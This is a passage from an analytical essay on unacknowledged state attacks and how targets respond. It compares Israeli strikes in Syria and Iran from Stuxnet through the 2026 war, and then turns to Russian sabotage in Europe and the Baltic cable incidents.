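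Eisenkot's figures also call every earlier count into question. Shelah and Valensi chart 22 strikes attributed to Israel in Syria between 2013 and 2017, including seven in 2017. In September 2018 Katz put the total at more than 200 in two years. These numbers do not directly contradict each other, because some count bombs or targets rather than strikes, but seven reported strikes are hard to reconcile with near-daily ones. If Eisenkot was not exaggerating, outsiders missed most of the campaign, and many of the less famous strikes may have been actual secrets rather than open ones.

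Israel had only loosened its silence over its strikes in Syria, though the Jerusalem Post's *The end of the ambiguity policy* announced that Israel had abandoned it. In the following years the IDF went back to declining comment on most strikes there. In 2022 Eyal Zamir, a general who later became chief of staff, was still recommending low-signature action against Iran "while preserving deniability" (quoted in INSS, 2023).

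### Open strikes after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Two days later the IDF announced that it had carried out about 480 strikes on Syria within 48 hours, destroying most of the country's strategic weapons, and that its navy had wrecked the Syrian fleet. Israeli leaders said they were keeping these weapons out of the hands of extremists. In January 2025 the IDF also disclosed that its commandos had raided an underground missile factory near Masyaf the previous September, an operation it had declined to discuss while Assad was in power.

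The new Syrian leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, condemned the Israeli attacks but said Syria was too exhausted by war for another conflict. Iran had withdrawn its forces, and Russia was trying to keep its bases under the new government. Israel's silence was therefore no longer useful for discouraging retaliation from within Syria.

Israel also had demands for al-Sharaa's new government, and unclaimed strikes could have done the same damage but would not have conveyed them. On 2 May 2025 Israeli aircraft struck near the presidential palace in Damascus. Netanyahu and Katz, by then defence minister, called the attack a message that Syrian troops must not move south of the capital or threaten the Druze, a religious minority with close ties to Israel. On 16 July, during fighting between government forces and Druze militias, Israel bombed the defence ministry in Damascus and announced it at once. Syria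 pulled its troops out of the Druze city of Sweida, and American mediators arranged a truce.

Some retaliation continued. In November 2025 gunmen in the village of Beit Jinn wounded six Israeli soldiers during a raid that the IDF announced, and Israeli fire killed 13 Syrians, but the clash did not spread. In January 2026, at US-mediated talks in Paris, Israel and Syria agreed to set up a dedicated communication cell to prevent escalation. Under Assad, Israel had relied on Russia to pass messages to Damascus.

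After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the IDF moved towards openly destroying threats before they matured, in Syria and elsewhere. Ynet describes the campaign between the wars as a precursor of that doctrine.

### Silence or weakness

Israeli officials considered the 2007 policy of silence a success. In their view, according to PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (2018), the raid destroyed the reactor, avoided escalation and strengthened deterrence. The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel had never admitted to the 2007 air strike deep inside Syria* also argues that refusing to acknowledge the raid worked, because Assad tried to save face and did not retaliate. Another explanation for his restraint is that Syria could not risk a war with Israel and would not have retaliated even if Israel had acknowledged the raid.

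| Israeli attack in Syria | Did Israel claim it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Militant camp near Damascus, October 2003 | Yes | Syria complained to the UN Security Council |
| Al-Kibar reactor, September 2007 | No | Syria protested and reserved the right to retaliate |
| Arms convoy, January 2013 | No, though Barak hinted at it | None |
| Hezbollah and Iranian officers near Quneitra, January 2015 | No | Hezbollah killed two Israeli soldiers |
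| T-4 air base, April 2018 | No, though Russia named Israel | Iran fired rockets the next month |
| Syrian weapons stockpiles, December 2024 | Yes | Syria protested |

The 2003 strike fits poorly with the Israeli account. Israel openly bombed a target near Damascus four years before al-Kibar, when Assad was already president and Syria was not in a civil war, and Syria responded only with diplomacy. Assad also stayed out of Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006. Both episodes suggest that he would probably have avoided a war in 2007 even if Olmert had publicly claimed the raid.

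Still, silence may have made that choice easier. The reactor mattered far more to Assad than a militant camp, and an Israeli announcement would have forced him to explain it. The American briefing of April 2008 is a partial test, because it publicly exposed both the reactor and Israel's role. Assad did not retaliate then either, and the indirect peace talks with Israel that had begun through Turkey in February continued until December. But the briefing came seven months after the strike, when the humiliation was much easier to ignore.

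Israel claimed neither of the two strikes that drew armed retaliation. Both killed members of an organisation that was able and willing to fight back. Among those killed in a daylight air strike near Quneitra were an Iranian general and the son of Hezbollah's former military chief. Ten days later, without any admission from Israel, Hezbollah fired anti-tank missiles at an Israeli convoy. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, boasted that his men had matched the time of day and the number of vehicles in the Israeli strike. Iran likewise responded to the April 2024 bombing of its consulate in Damascus by attacking Israel directly.

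This comparison is crude, because Israel had most reason to keep quiet about the attacks most likely to bring retaliation. The responses in 2015 and 2018 might have been larger if Israel had claimed the attacks. Still, who died and how strong their side was predict the responses in the table better than whether Israel claimed the attack. Syria's behaviour also fits this pattern. It ignored strikes while it was fighting for survival, and started shooting at Israeli aircraft in earnest once Russia and Iran had rescued it. Israel was also becoming more open about its strikes around then, so it is hard to tell whether strength or openness better explains the responses in 2018. The evidence from December 2024 is clearer, because Israel claimed the heaviest bombardment of all and the Syrian government, which had almost no means of retaliating, did not retaliate.

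### The argument among Israelis

Eisenkot and Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel, defended the campaign in the Washington Institute's *The Campaign Between Wars* in 2019. They credited it with much of the long quiet on Israel's northern border and recommended it to other states confronting Iran's allies. They wrote that Israeli leaders knew any operation could set off a war and had a strict process for managing the risk. In their account, intelligence and military superiority kept the peace at least as much as discretion did.

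Shelah and Valensi think Israel's enemies drew the wrong lesson from the campaign. Because Israel judged every strike by whether it might lead to war, Hezbollah concluded that Israel was afraid of one. It moved its missile production into Lebanon, where Israel was reluctant to bomb, and grew more willing to take risks. When drones hit a Hezbollah site in Beirut in August 2019, the group fired at an Israeli outpost and a military ambulance within days. Shelah and Valensi accept that the strikes left Hezbollah with far fewer precision missiles than it wanted, but doubt that they achieved much else.

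Danny Citrinowicz, who once headed the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence's research division, argued in *Has Israel's campaign between wars reached an impasse* that the strikes could delay Iran's entrenchment in Syria but not prevent it. He also argued that stepping them up might lead to war with Hezbollah or Iran. Ynet's *Israel's war between wars* had already asked whether the campaign was postponing the next war or bringing it closer.

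These critics object mainly to the strikes and the limits Israel set on them, and say much less about its refusal to claim responsibility. Their argument still applies to Israel's silence if Hezbollah took it as another sign that Israel feared a war. Carson's theory depends on the other side noticing that an attacker wants to keep a conflict small. Nasrallah did notice, and in May 2023 he told the Israelis that Hezbollah, not Israel, was threatening all-out war.

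## Israel's silence over attacks in Iran

For most of the past two decades Iran, unlike Syria, could strike back at Israel. During that time Israel sabotaged Iranian nuclear sites and killed Iranian officials without admitting it, then began announcing its attacks in October 2024. If acknowledgment matters much, Iran should have responded more sharply to the attacks Israel claimed than to similar ones it did not.

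### Stuxnet

The earliest case, the Stuxnet worm, is the best-documented sabotage of one state's technical programme by other states. It attacked Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, at Natanz, which uses thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the isotope needed for reactor fuel or bombs. The worm took over the devices that control the speed of the centrifuges' motors. It ran the centrifuges too fast for 15 minutes and, weeks later, slowed them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes, while switching off the alarms that would have warned operators.

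The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* inferred from the frequencies in Stuxnet's code that the target was the IR-1, Iran's standard centrifuge. The attackers failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but they may have succeeded if they wanted to break a limited number and stay hidden.

The Stuxnet attacks stayed hidden for about a year. In *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, a study for the security company Symantec, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran that the attackers had targeted between June 2009 and May 2010. An antivirus firm in Belarus found the worm in June 2010. International inspectors had already seen that almost 1,000 centrifuges were offline in late 2009, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Stuxnet software worm hit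 5 industrial facilities in Iran*. Participants in the operation later said they had wanted Iranian engineers to blame faulty parts or their own incompetence. Because the sabotage was actually secret during this period, Iran did not know of an attack it could respond to.

After researchers published their analyses, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that a software attack had affected centrifuges, but Iran still did not say that Stuxnet had hit Natanz.

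In June 2012 The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) reported, based on interviews with participants, that the attacks were part of an operation called Olympic Games, which began under George W. Bush. A programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz in 2010, and Barack Obama ordered the attacks to continue anyway. The Times reported that the last wave, weeks after the worm's discovery, temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges. Inspectors had noticed a loss of about the same size months earlier, so either there were two such losses or one of the dates is wrong. The Washington Post also attributed the worm to American and Israeli experts, in an article that Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) excerpted alongside the Times account.

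Neither government confirmed the reports. The US government investigated the leak without acknowledging the operation, and in 2016 James Cartwright, a retired general, pleaded guilty to lying to the investigators.

Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and built up its own hacking forces. From late 2011 hackers working for Iranian companies flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and from September 2012 they did so almost every week. A leaked National Security Agency memo of April 2013 described these attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector. The attacks intensified three months after newspapers named those behind the centrifuge sabotage, which might suggest that exposure provoked Iran even without an official admission. But the European Union had also just stopped buying Iranian oil, and other malware had wiped computers at Iran's oil ministry in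 April 2012. Iran's response was slow and moderate, and Iran did not admit it either.

### Nuclear responses to sabotage

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. An unknown group calling itself the Cheetahs of the Homeland claimed responsibility in emails to journalists. Iranian officials at first called the explosion an "incident" and later sabotage. In September they announced that they would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain, where it would be much harder to attack.

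That November, on a road outside Tehran, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's secret work on nuclear weapons. In 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu had displayed files that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse and told his audience to remember Fakhrizadeh's name. Iran immediately blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. Four days after the killing, Iran's parliament voted to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, far above the 3.67 per cent the 2015 nuclear deal allowed, and Iran began doing so in January.

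In late February an explosion damaged an Israeli-owned cargo ship in the Gulf of Oman. *Seeking retribution, Iran fights parallel shadow wars* (Lappin, 2021) interpreted it as part of Iran's retaliation for Fakhrizadeh's killing. Iran denied any involvement.

On 11 April 2021 sabotage cut the power to the underground centrifuges at Natanz. Few details emerged and Iran released no pictures of the damage, as RFE/RL (2021) noted. Israel's government did not claim the attack, but Israeli media openly attributed it to the Mossad. The next day Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, complained to the UN secretary-general that Israel "now boasts" about it, according to The Iran Primer, a reference website. Tehran thus treated Israeli press leaks as an admission.

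On 13 April Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency verified the next day that the preparations were almost complete, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), and production started within the week. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, recorded that an Iranian diplomat also promised to replace the damaged centrifuges and add 1,000 with 50 per cent more capacity.

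President Hassan Rouhani told his cabinet that enriching uranium to 60% was a response to the sabotage, according to Iran Watch, which tracks the country's weapons programmes. But Iran was also negotiating in Vienna over reviving the nuclear deal, and its government said it could quickly reverse the move if Washington lifted sanctions, as Reuters' *Iran says 60% enrichment meant to show nuclear prowess, is reversible* (2021) reported. Some of Iran's leaders probably already wanted the extra leverage, and the sabotage gave them a justification.

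Enriching uranium lets Iran respond to an unacknowledged attack without killing anyone or having to prove who was responsible, and UN inspectors confirm the enrichment publicly. It also undid part of what the saboteurs had achieved. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and that stockpile was one of Israel's reasons for going to war.

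Two months after the blackout, a drone attack hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras from the site and did not agree to replacements until December. According to Crisis Group, an Iranian official blamed Israel and said that "whenever sabotage has happened, our strength has increased". That was partly bravado, but by then Iran was enriching uranium to a higher level and under less supervision than before the attacks began.

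### The consulate and Isfahan

Iran also responded outside its nuclear program. In March 2022 it openly fired ballistic missiles at what it called an Israeli base in Erbil, northern Iraq. The press reported that Israel had destroyed many Iranian drones a month earlier, in an unclaimed attack in western Iran. Breaking Defense's *With missile attack and alleged espionage, Israel-Iran ‘shadow war’ slips* (2022) described the missile strike as unprecedented and linked it to a cyberattack and an alleged sabotage plot in the same few days.

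On 1 April 2024 Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Iran's diplomatic compound in Damascus and killed seven officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, including General Mohammad Reza Zahedi. Israel did not acknowledge the strike, although its military spokesman told CNN that the building was a disguised military site, not a consulate. Twelve days later Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, its first direct attack on the country from Iranian soil. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them, and Iran's mission to the UN said the matter could be "deemed concluded".

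Israel's silence had not prevented Iran's largest attack on it up to that point. The Stimson Center's *How to Prevent All-Out War Between Iran and Israel* suggests that Iran retaliated because Israel might have taken inaction as permission to keep killing Revolutionary Guard commanders. In the worked example above, this means repeated attacks had raised D, the benefit of deterring more of them, until it outweighed the risk of war. Iran justified its response by citing the right of self-defence and the protected status of diplomatic premises, and neither argument required Israel to admit responsibility.

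Israel retaliated on 19 April with a small strike on an air-defence site near Isfahan that protects some of Iran's most important nuclear facilities. Its government again said nothing, but Itamar Ben-Gvir, the far-right national security minister, posted a slang word meaning "feeble". Iranian media gleefully repeated it, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel, Iran draw after Isfahan attack* (2024). Italy's foreign minister said that Washington had received last-minute notice, and a senior American official told reporters anonymously that Israeli jets had fired three missiles from outside Iran, as Good Morning America reported. Iranian media did not mention missiles and claimed that air defences had shot down three drones. Iran did not retaliate.

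Tehran chooses case by case how to respond publicly to Israeli attacks, and it played this one down. In PBS NewsHour's *Why Israeli and Iranian officials downplayed apparent retaliatory strike in central Iran*, the Iran specialist Suzanne Maloney called the reaction "par for the course" because Iran had never acknowledged earlier Israeli operations. That is too sweeping, since Zarif had protested loudly about Natanz.

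*Assessing Israel's Strike on Iran*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains Iran's restraint after the Isfahan strike mostly by the strike's design, so the case is weaker evidence for the value of silence than it looks. Israel probably destroyed a single radar, which Iran seemed to have replaced within a day. It was a short-range radar that guides interceptor missiles, so Iran could still see distant aircraft and had less reason to fear a bigger raid. The strike also resembled earlier drone attacks, which Iran was used to dismissing. According to Crisis Group, after drones hit a military workshop in Isfahan in January 2023, the defence ministry said they had caused no disruption.

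Iran's story about three small drones would probably have been much harder to tell if Israel had announced that its jets had penetrated Iran's best air defences. An anonymous American briefing contradicted the story just as clearly, but Iranian leaders could ignore an unnamed official more easily than an Israeli government statement.

### The killing of Haniyeh

On 31 July 2024 an explosion killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, in a government guesthouse in Tehran, hours after he had attended the Iranian president's inauguration. Israel neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. Iran promised revenge and then waited two months. President Masoud Pezeshkian later said that Western governments had promised a ceasefire in Gaza if Iran held back.

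On 1 October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, saying it was avenging Haniyeh, Hezbollah's leader Hassan Nasrallah and an Iranian general who died with Nasrallah. Israel had announced three days earlier that it had killed Nasrallah. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the attack was a response to Haniyeh's death, or whether Iran would have fired at all if Nasrallah had lived.

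On 23 December Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, admitted that Israel had killed Haniyeh, while threatening Houthi leaders with the same fate. This is the closest of these cases to an experiment, because the admission came separately from the attack. Tehran already knew who was responsible, so Katz only made it official. Iran protested to the United Nations and did nothing else. However, it had already taken its revenge, and Assad had fallen two weeks before, so a new attack would have been harder to justify and more dangerous.

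### The attacks Israel announced

On 26 October 2024 Israel responded to the missile attack with air strikes on Iranian air defences and missile factories, and announced them the same morning. The New York Times' *Israel’s ‘Shadow War’ enters a new era of strife* called this the first military operation inside Iran that Israel had publicly acknowledged. The strikes killed four Iranian soldiers and did far more damage than the strike at Isfahan.

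Iran played them down too. Its air defence headquarters reported "limited damage", and Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, said people should neither exaggerate nor underestimate the attack, according to statements collected in AGSIW's *Iran’s State-Censored Media Calls Israeli Attack Limited*. A week later he promised a crushing response, which did not come in the following months.

Israel acknowledged the attack but not everything it hit. One target was reportedly an active, undeclared nuclear weapons facility, as Lawfare noted, but Israel's announcement that day mentioned only missile factories and air defences. Iran could not complain about losing the facility without admitting that it existed. Assad had been in the same position over al-Kibar. A state can therefore claim an attack and still leave its victim able to deny what was hit.

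In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed senior commanders and scientists, and the Mossad published footage of its agents' part in the operation. Iran fired back the same day and, by Israeli estimates, launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones over 12 days. The United States bombed three nuclear sites near the end of the war, and President Trump announced the strikes himself. Iran responded with one salvo at the American air base in Qatar, after warning the Americans in advance.

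Eisenstadt (2026) points out in *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran* that this limited response contradicted predictions of massive retaliation. He argues that Tehran's main concern is to avoid another long war, because it remembers the one with Iraq in the 1980s. Even when Iran attacked openly in 2024, it struck once, from a distance, and then stood down. Iran also suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, so it did not limit its nuclear responses to unclaimed attacks.

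Dozens of unexplained fires and explosions followed in Iran that summer. Officials publicly blamed gas leaks and similar causes, while some privately suspected Israeli sabotage. When explosions hit two Iranian cities on 31 January 2026, two Israeli officials denied that Israel was involved, according to Sada El-Balad, an Egyptian news site. Such denials weaken a policy of silence, because a later refusal to comment is easier to read as a confession.

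The issue hardly mattered four weeks later, when Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran on 28 February and killed Khamenei. Reuters' *Israel says it launched pre-emptive attack against Iran* (2026) reported Israel's announcement that day. Iran fired missiles at Israel, American bases and Arab states across the region, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route.

### Unclaimed strikes in the 2026 war

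Iran's Arab neighbours then began their own unacknowledged attacks. Saudi Arabia bombed Iran in late March, after weeks of Iranian fire, and told Tehran but not the public, which let it threaten Iran without challenging it openly. Iranian and Western officials cited in Daily Sabah's *Iran faced covert Saudi Arabia attacks during wider Mideast war* said that intensive diplomacy and threats of further retaliation followed, and that the two countries reached an understanding. Missile and drone attacks on Saudi Arabia fell from more than 105 in the last week of March to just over 25 in the first six days of April, according to a Reuters count cited in L'Orient Today's *After the UAE, Saudi Arabia also reportedly carried out secret attacks*.

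The United Arab Emirates was less successful. In early April it reportedly bombed a refinery on Iran's Lavan Island, starting a large fire and stopping much of the production. It never acknowledged the strike, but it did not deny the story when it came out and pointed to its right to respond to hostile acts, according to Ynet's *UAE secretly struck Iran*. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at the Emirates and Kuwait, according to JNS's *UAE conducted secret strikes against Iran*. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates both stayed silent in public, so silence cannot explain why Iran treated them differently. Riyadh's regular contact with Tehran is a more likely explanation, though a general ceasefire was also close and may also have mattered.

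On 9 July, shortly after the American military said it had finished a round of strikes, more explosions hit southern Iran. Nobody claimed responsibility. An American official denied new US strikes, and Iran did not directly blame anyone, although one member of parliament threatened the Emirates. Iran fired at Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait and Qatar that day, but it may have been responding to the earlier American strikes. Gambrell (2026) notes in *Who launched the latest airstrikes against Iran?* that Israel now usually claims its attacks on Iran immediately. Its silence in July therefore pointed suspicion elsewhere, whereas its silence in 2020 had seemed to confirm its responsibility.

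### Comparing the responses

| Attack | Visibility | Acknowledged? | Harm | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Hidden for about a year | No | About 1,000 centrifuges | Cyberattacks on US banks | Over a year |
| Natanz assembly hall, July 2020 | High | No | Hall wrecked | New hall inside a mountain | Two months |
| Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | High | No | One scientist | 20% enrichment, suspected attack on a ship | Five weeks, three months |
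| Natanz power supply, April 2021 | Blackout reported, no pictures | No | Unknown number of centrifuges | 60% enrichment | Two days |
| Damascus consulate, April 2024 | High | No | Seven officers | Over 300 missiles and drones | 12 days |
| Isfahan, April 2024 | Explosions heard, damage unclear | No | One radar | None | – |
| Haniyeh, July 2024 | High | After five months | An official guest | About 180 missiles, partly for later killings | Two months |
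| Israeli air strikes, October 2024 | High | Yes | Air defences, missile factories, four soldiers | Threats only | – |
| Israeli attack, June 2025 | High | Yes | Commanders, scientists, nuclear sites | About 550 missiles and 1,000 drones, inspections suspended | Same day |
| Israeli and US attack, February 2026 | High | Yes | The supreme leader and others | Missiles across the region, strait closed | Same day |
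| Saudi strikes, March 2026 | Hidden from the public | Only privately | Unclear | Understanding to de-escalate | Days |
| Lavan refinery, April 2026 | High, attacker unclear | No | Much of the refinery's output | Missiles and drones at two Gulf states | Short |
| Southern Iran, July 2026 | High, attacker unknown | No | Unclear | Missiles at four states, perhaps for US strikes | Same day |

In the table, two of the three attacks that Israel announced at the time led to immediate war, while most of the unclaimed ones drew a slower or indirect response. This pattern fits the theory, but the two attacks that led to war were also by far the most destructive. Iran would almost certainly have fought back even if Israel had said nothing, because no government could have treated the bombing of its capital and the death of its supreme leader as a mysterious incident.

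Iran's responses to claimed and unclaimed attacks differ much less when the attacks are similar. The unclaimed strike at Isfahan and the strikes Israel claimed in October 2024 both hit air defences in the same year, and Iran did not respond militarily to either. The October strikes did more damage and drew louder threats, so acknowledgment may have affected what Iranian leaders said more than what they did.

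The target helps explain how Iran responded. Iran mostly responded to the sabotage of nuclear equipment in 2020 and 2021 by changing its nuclear programme, but it fired missiles after Israel killed senior officers on diplomatic premises. Fakhrizadeh's death drew both a nuclear response and a suspected attack on a ship, which fits his roles as a scientist and defence ministry official.

The harm done by an attack explains the scale of the response fairly well, though not completely. The October 2024 strikes weakened Iran's defences more than the consulate bombing had, yet Iran did not retaliate. It had lost much of its ability to protect itself, and Hezbollah, its strongest ally, was in no condition to help. Besides harm and target, the explanation should include Iran's capacity to fight further, which Syria lacked in December 2024.

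These 13 cases cannot settle the question. Israel claimed none of its attacks inside Iran before October 2024 and several of the largest ones afterwards, so acknowledgment coincided with more severe attacks and the start of a regional war. The attacks are also not independent, since Iran responded to some in light of earlier ones and fired a single salvo for several at once. Iran also decides which explosions to call sabotage, and the table leaves out any attack that Iran successfully passed off as an accident. Those attacks would be the best evidence that silence works, and there may have been many.

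Iran never openly fired at Israel from its own territory during more than a decade of unacknowledged sabotage before 2024. Israel's silence may have contributed to that restraint, but so may Iran's caution and its preference for acting through allies. A very damaging attack that Israel refused to claim would help distinguish between these explanations. The closest case is the 2024 bombing of Iran's consulate in Damascus, which Iran answered with more than 300 missiles and drones.

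## Russian sabotage in Europe and damage to undersea cables

Syria and Iran could each decide alone whether to retaliate against Israel, but most of the European countries that accuse Russia of arson, parcel bombs and cable-cutting belong to NATO, whose 32 members must agree before acting together. Russia denies the accusations. The evidence against Russia is strong for some of the fires, but several of the cable cuts that politicians called sabotage were probably accidents.

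### Crimea

Few governments believed Putin in March 2014 when he suggested that the soldiers in Crimea had bought their uniforms in military surplus stores. By the time he admitted in April that Russian troops had been there, Russia had annexed the territory. Mikhail Troitskiy, then at a Moscow university, argued in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, that this kind of denial is worthwhile when it gives a state time to change the situation on the ground.

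From April 2014 Moscow gave Western leaders similar assurances about the fighting in eastern Ukraine, and they lost trust in its official statements. Some began to suspect that Russia wanted to dismantle Ukraine or discredit NATO. Russia's refusal to admit the intervention made its aims look bigger, whereas Carson's theory would suggest that it signalled restraint. Troitskiy still thought that an open campaign would have been worse for Russia, because it would have brought harsher sanctions and a risk of fighting NATO.

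### Recruits, criminals and ships

According to CEPA's *No Magic Bullet to End Russian Sabotage*, the Soviet Union kept sabotage in the West in reserve for an open war that never came. Russia now uses it in peacetime. It relies mostly on people who are not intelligence officers, partly because European governments expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats in 2022, many of them suspected spies.

RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment* describes how an agency can split an operation into small jobs. A handler contacts strangers through an encrypted app and offers money for one task, such as photographing a warehouse or posting a parcel. The recruit may hire others. Some recruits do not know they are working for a state, and if the police catch one, he can often give them only an online alias.

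Criminal gangs also help governments hide their role. American prosecutors say that Iran's intelligence ministry used a drug smuggler to arrange the murder of a dissident, and that the smuggler offered two Canadians, one of them a Hells Angel, $350,000 plus travel expenses. A gang already has its own reasons for violence, so the police can solve the crime without finding the government behind it.

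Merchant ships can obscure a state's link to an act without anyone planning it. The tanker Eagle S, which cut five Baltic cables in 2024, carried Russian oil under the flag of the Cook Islands. Its owner was in the United Arab Emirates, its manager was in India, and its senior officers were Georgian and Indian. Ships like this form Russia's "shadow fleet", which exports oil in defiance of Western sanctions. Russia had a commercial reason to use the ship, so the cargo proves very little about who was responsible for the damage.

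The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out sabotage in NATO countries, and it said Finland's seizure of the Eagle S was of little concern to it. Whether international law holds a state responsible for people it hires so indirectly is a separate question.

### A warehouse in London and four parcels

On 20 March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, from which a Ukrainian-owned business shipped aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire, organised the attack for the Wagner Group. His contact on Telegram used the name Privet Bot and advised him to watch *The Americans*, a television series about Soviet spies. Earl recruited Jake Reeves, who helped find the arsonists. One of them livestreamed the fire on his phone.

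The fire caused about £1 million of damage. Privet Bot then complained that Earl had acted without approval and would not get the full payment. The two had also discussed burning down a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnapping their owner, a Russian critic of the Kremlin.

Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty under the National Security Act 2023, which made it a crime to help a foreign power in this way. A jury convicted three other men of aggravated arson, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison. The recruits hid Wagner's role badly, leaving their phones full of messages about it. Using cheap recruits also reduced the handler's control, as when Earl burned the warehouse before he was told to.

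In July 2024 someone posted four parcels from Vilnius with incendiary devices hidden in massage cushions. One caught fire at a DHL centre at Leipzig airport, one in Poland and one in a warehouse in Birmingham, and the device in the fourth failed. In September 2025 Lithuanian prosecutors named 15 suspects from Russia, Ukraine and the Baltic states, and linked the organisers to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

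Western officials suspected that the parcels were a rehearsal for fires on planes to North America. According to later press reports, the White House privately warned Moscow that it would hold Russia responsible if such an attack killed people. Washington did not need an admission or a verdict before threatening a response. Police in London and Vilnius could arrest the people who handled the fuel or the parcels, but not the people they believed had given the orders, who were in Russia.

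### How many attacks?

*Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, from CSIS, uses a database of Russian attacks in Europe. The number of attacks quadrupled between 2022 and 2023 and nearly tripled in 2024, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Sabotage as a New Normal*. CSIS counted only four cases of sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, which focused on critical infrastructure, also found a decline that year.

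The Associated Press has a much longer list. By November 2026 it had tracked around 200 incidents since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026). The lists differ largely because CSIS counts sabotage and attempted sabotage that its researchers attribute to Russia, while the Associated Press also counts other "malign activity", such as hacking and propaganda, that Western officials have blamed on Russia.

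Both methods can overcount. CSIS lists anchors among Russia's main weapons, although several intelligence services think the ships cut the cables by accident. The Associated Press depends on officials, who may be quick to blame Russia. Both can also miss attacks, especially recent ones, because investigators often need months to connect a fire to Moscow. Some of the fall in 2025 may therefore disappear as cases reach court. The fall could also be real, since European police had become better at finding Russia's recruits and Russia may have wanted to avoid trouble while it negotiated with Donald Trump over Ukraine.

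### Six incidents in the Baltic

Anchors and fishing gear cause most of the 150 to 200 undersea cable faults that companies repair around the world each year. A saboteur who drags an anchor can therefore claim it was an accident, and a careless crew can be mistaken for saboteurs.

| Date | Damage | Suspected ship and flag | Access to the ship | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Balticconnector gas pipeline (Finland–Estonia), telecom cables | Newnew Polar Bear, Hong Kong | None, as it sailed on | Chinese inquiry blamed a storm; Hong Kong charged the captain in 2025 |
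| November 2024 | Two telecom cables | Yi Peng 3, China | Visit alongside Chinese investigators | Swedish inquiry inconclusive |
| December 2024 | Estlink 2 power cable, four telecom cables | Eagle S, Cook Islands | Seizure by Finland | Dismissal in 2025, reversed on appeal in 2026 |
| January 2025 | Sweden–Latvia telecom cable | Vezhen, Malta | Seizure by Sweden | Swedish prosecutor ruled it an accident |
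| December 2025 | Two telecom cables | Fitburg, St Vincent and the Grenadines | Seizure by Finland | Two prison sentences in November 2026, open to appeal |
| January 2026 | Lithuania–Latvia telecom cable | A ship docked at Liepaja, Latvia | Boarding by Latvian police | No evidence against the ship |

Investigators' access to a ship depended mainly on where it stopped. The Yi Peng 3 anchored in international waters between Denmark and Sweden. *Cutting the Cord* (Kravets, 2026) reports that China let officials from four European countries board with its own investigators, but refused to let the Swedish prosecutor investigate on board. Finland persuaded the crews of the Eagle S and the Fitburg to enter its territorial waters, where its forces could take control of the ships.

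Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said nobody believed the November 2024 cable cuts were accidental. Five European foreign ministers denounced Moscow's "hybrid activities" at the time, but two European sources said their statement was not a direct response to the cuts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe nations investigate cut cables in the Baltic Sea*. European officials did not directly accuse Russia of cutting the cables.

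### Why the Eagle S case collapsed

On 25 December 2024 the Eagle S dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres. After it broke the first cable, Finnish officials radioed the ship, and the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up and secure. The ship sailed on for more than three hours and broke four more cables. Repairs to the Estlink 2 power cable took about six months and cost €55 million.

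The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025) reported that the Eagle S's voyage recorder was not working and that the ship's manager was alleged in court to have told the captain to destroy communications. But Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025) shows that prosecutors never accused anyone of cutting the cables on purpose, although some news reports said they had failed to prove intent. Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers with knowingly neglecting a worn-out anchor winch and failing to find out why the ship had slowed down.

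That choice gave the defence its best argument. Under Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, if a collision or other "incident of navigation" happens outside territorial waters, only the ship's flag state or the accused's home country may prosecute the crew. Governments adopted the rule after an international court decided in 1927 that Turkey could try a French officer over a collision. The District Court found in October 2025 that negligence with an anchor was an incident of navigation, so Finland could not try the men, though the Cook Islands, as the flag state, or their home countries, Georgia and India, could have.

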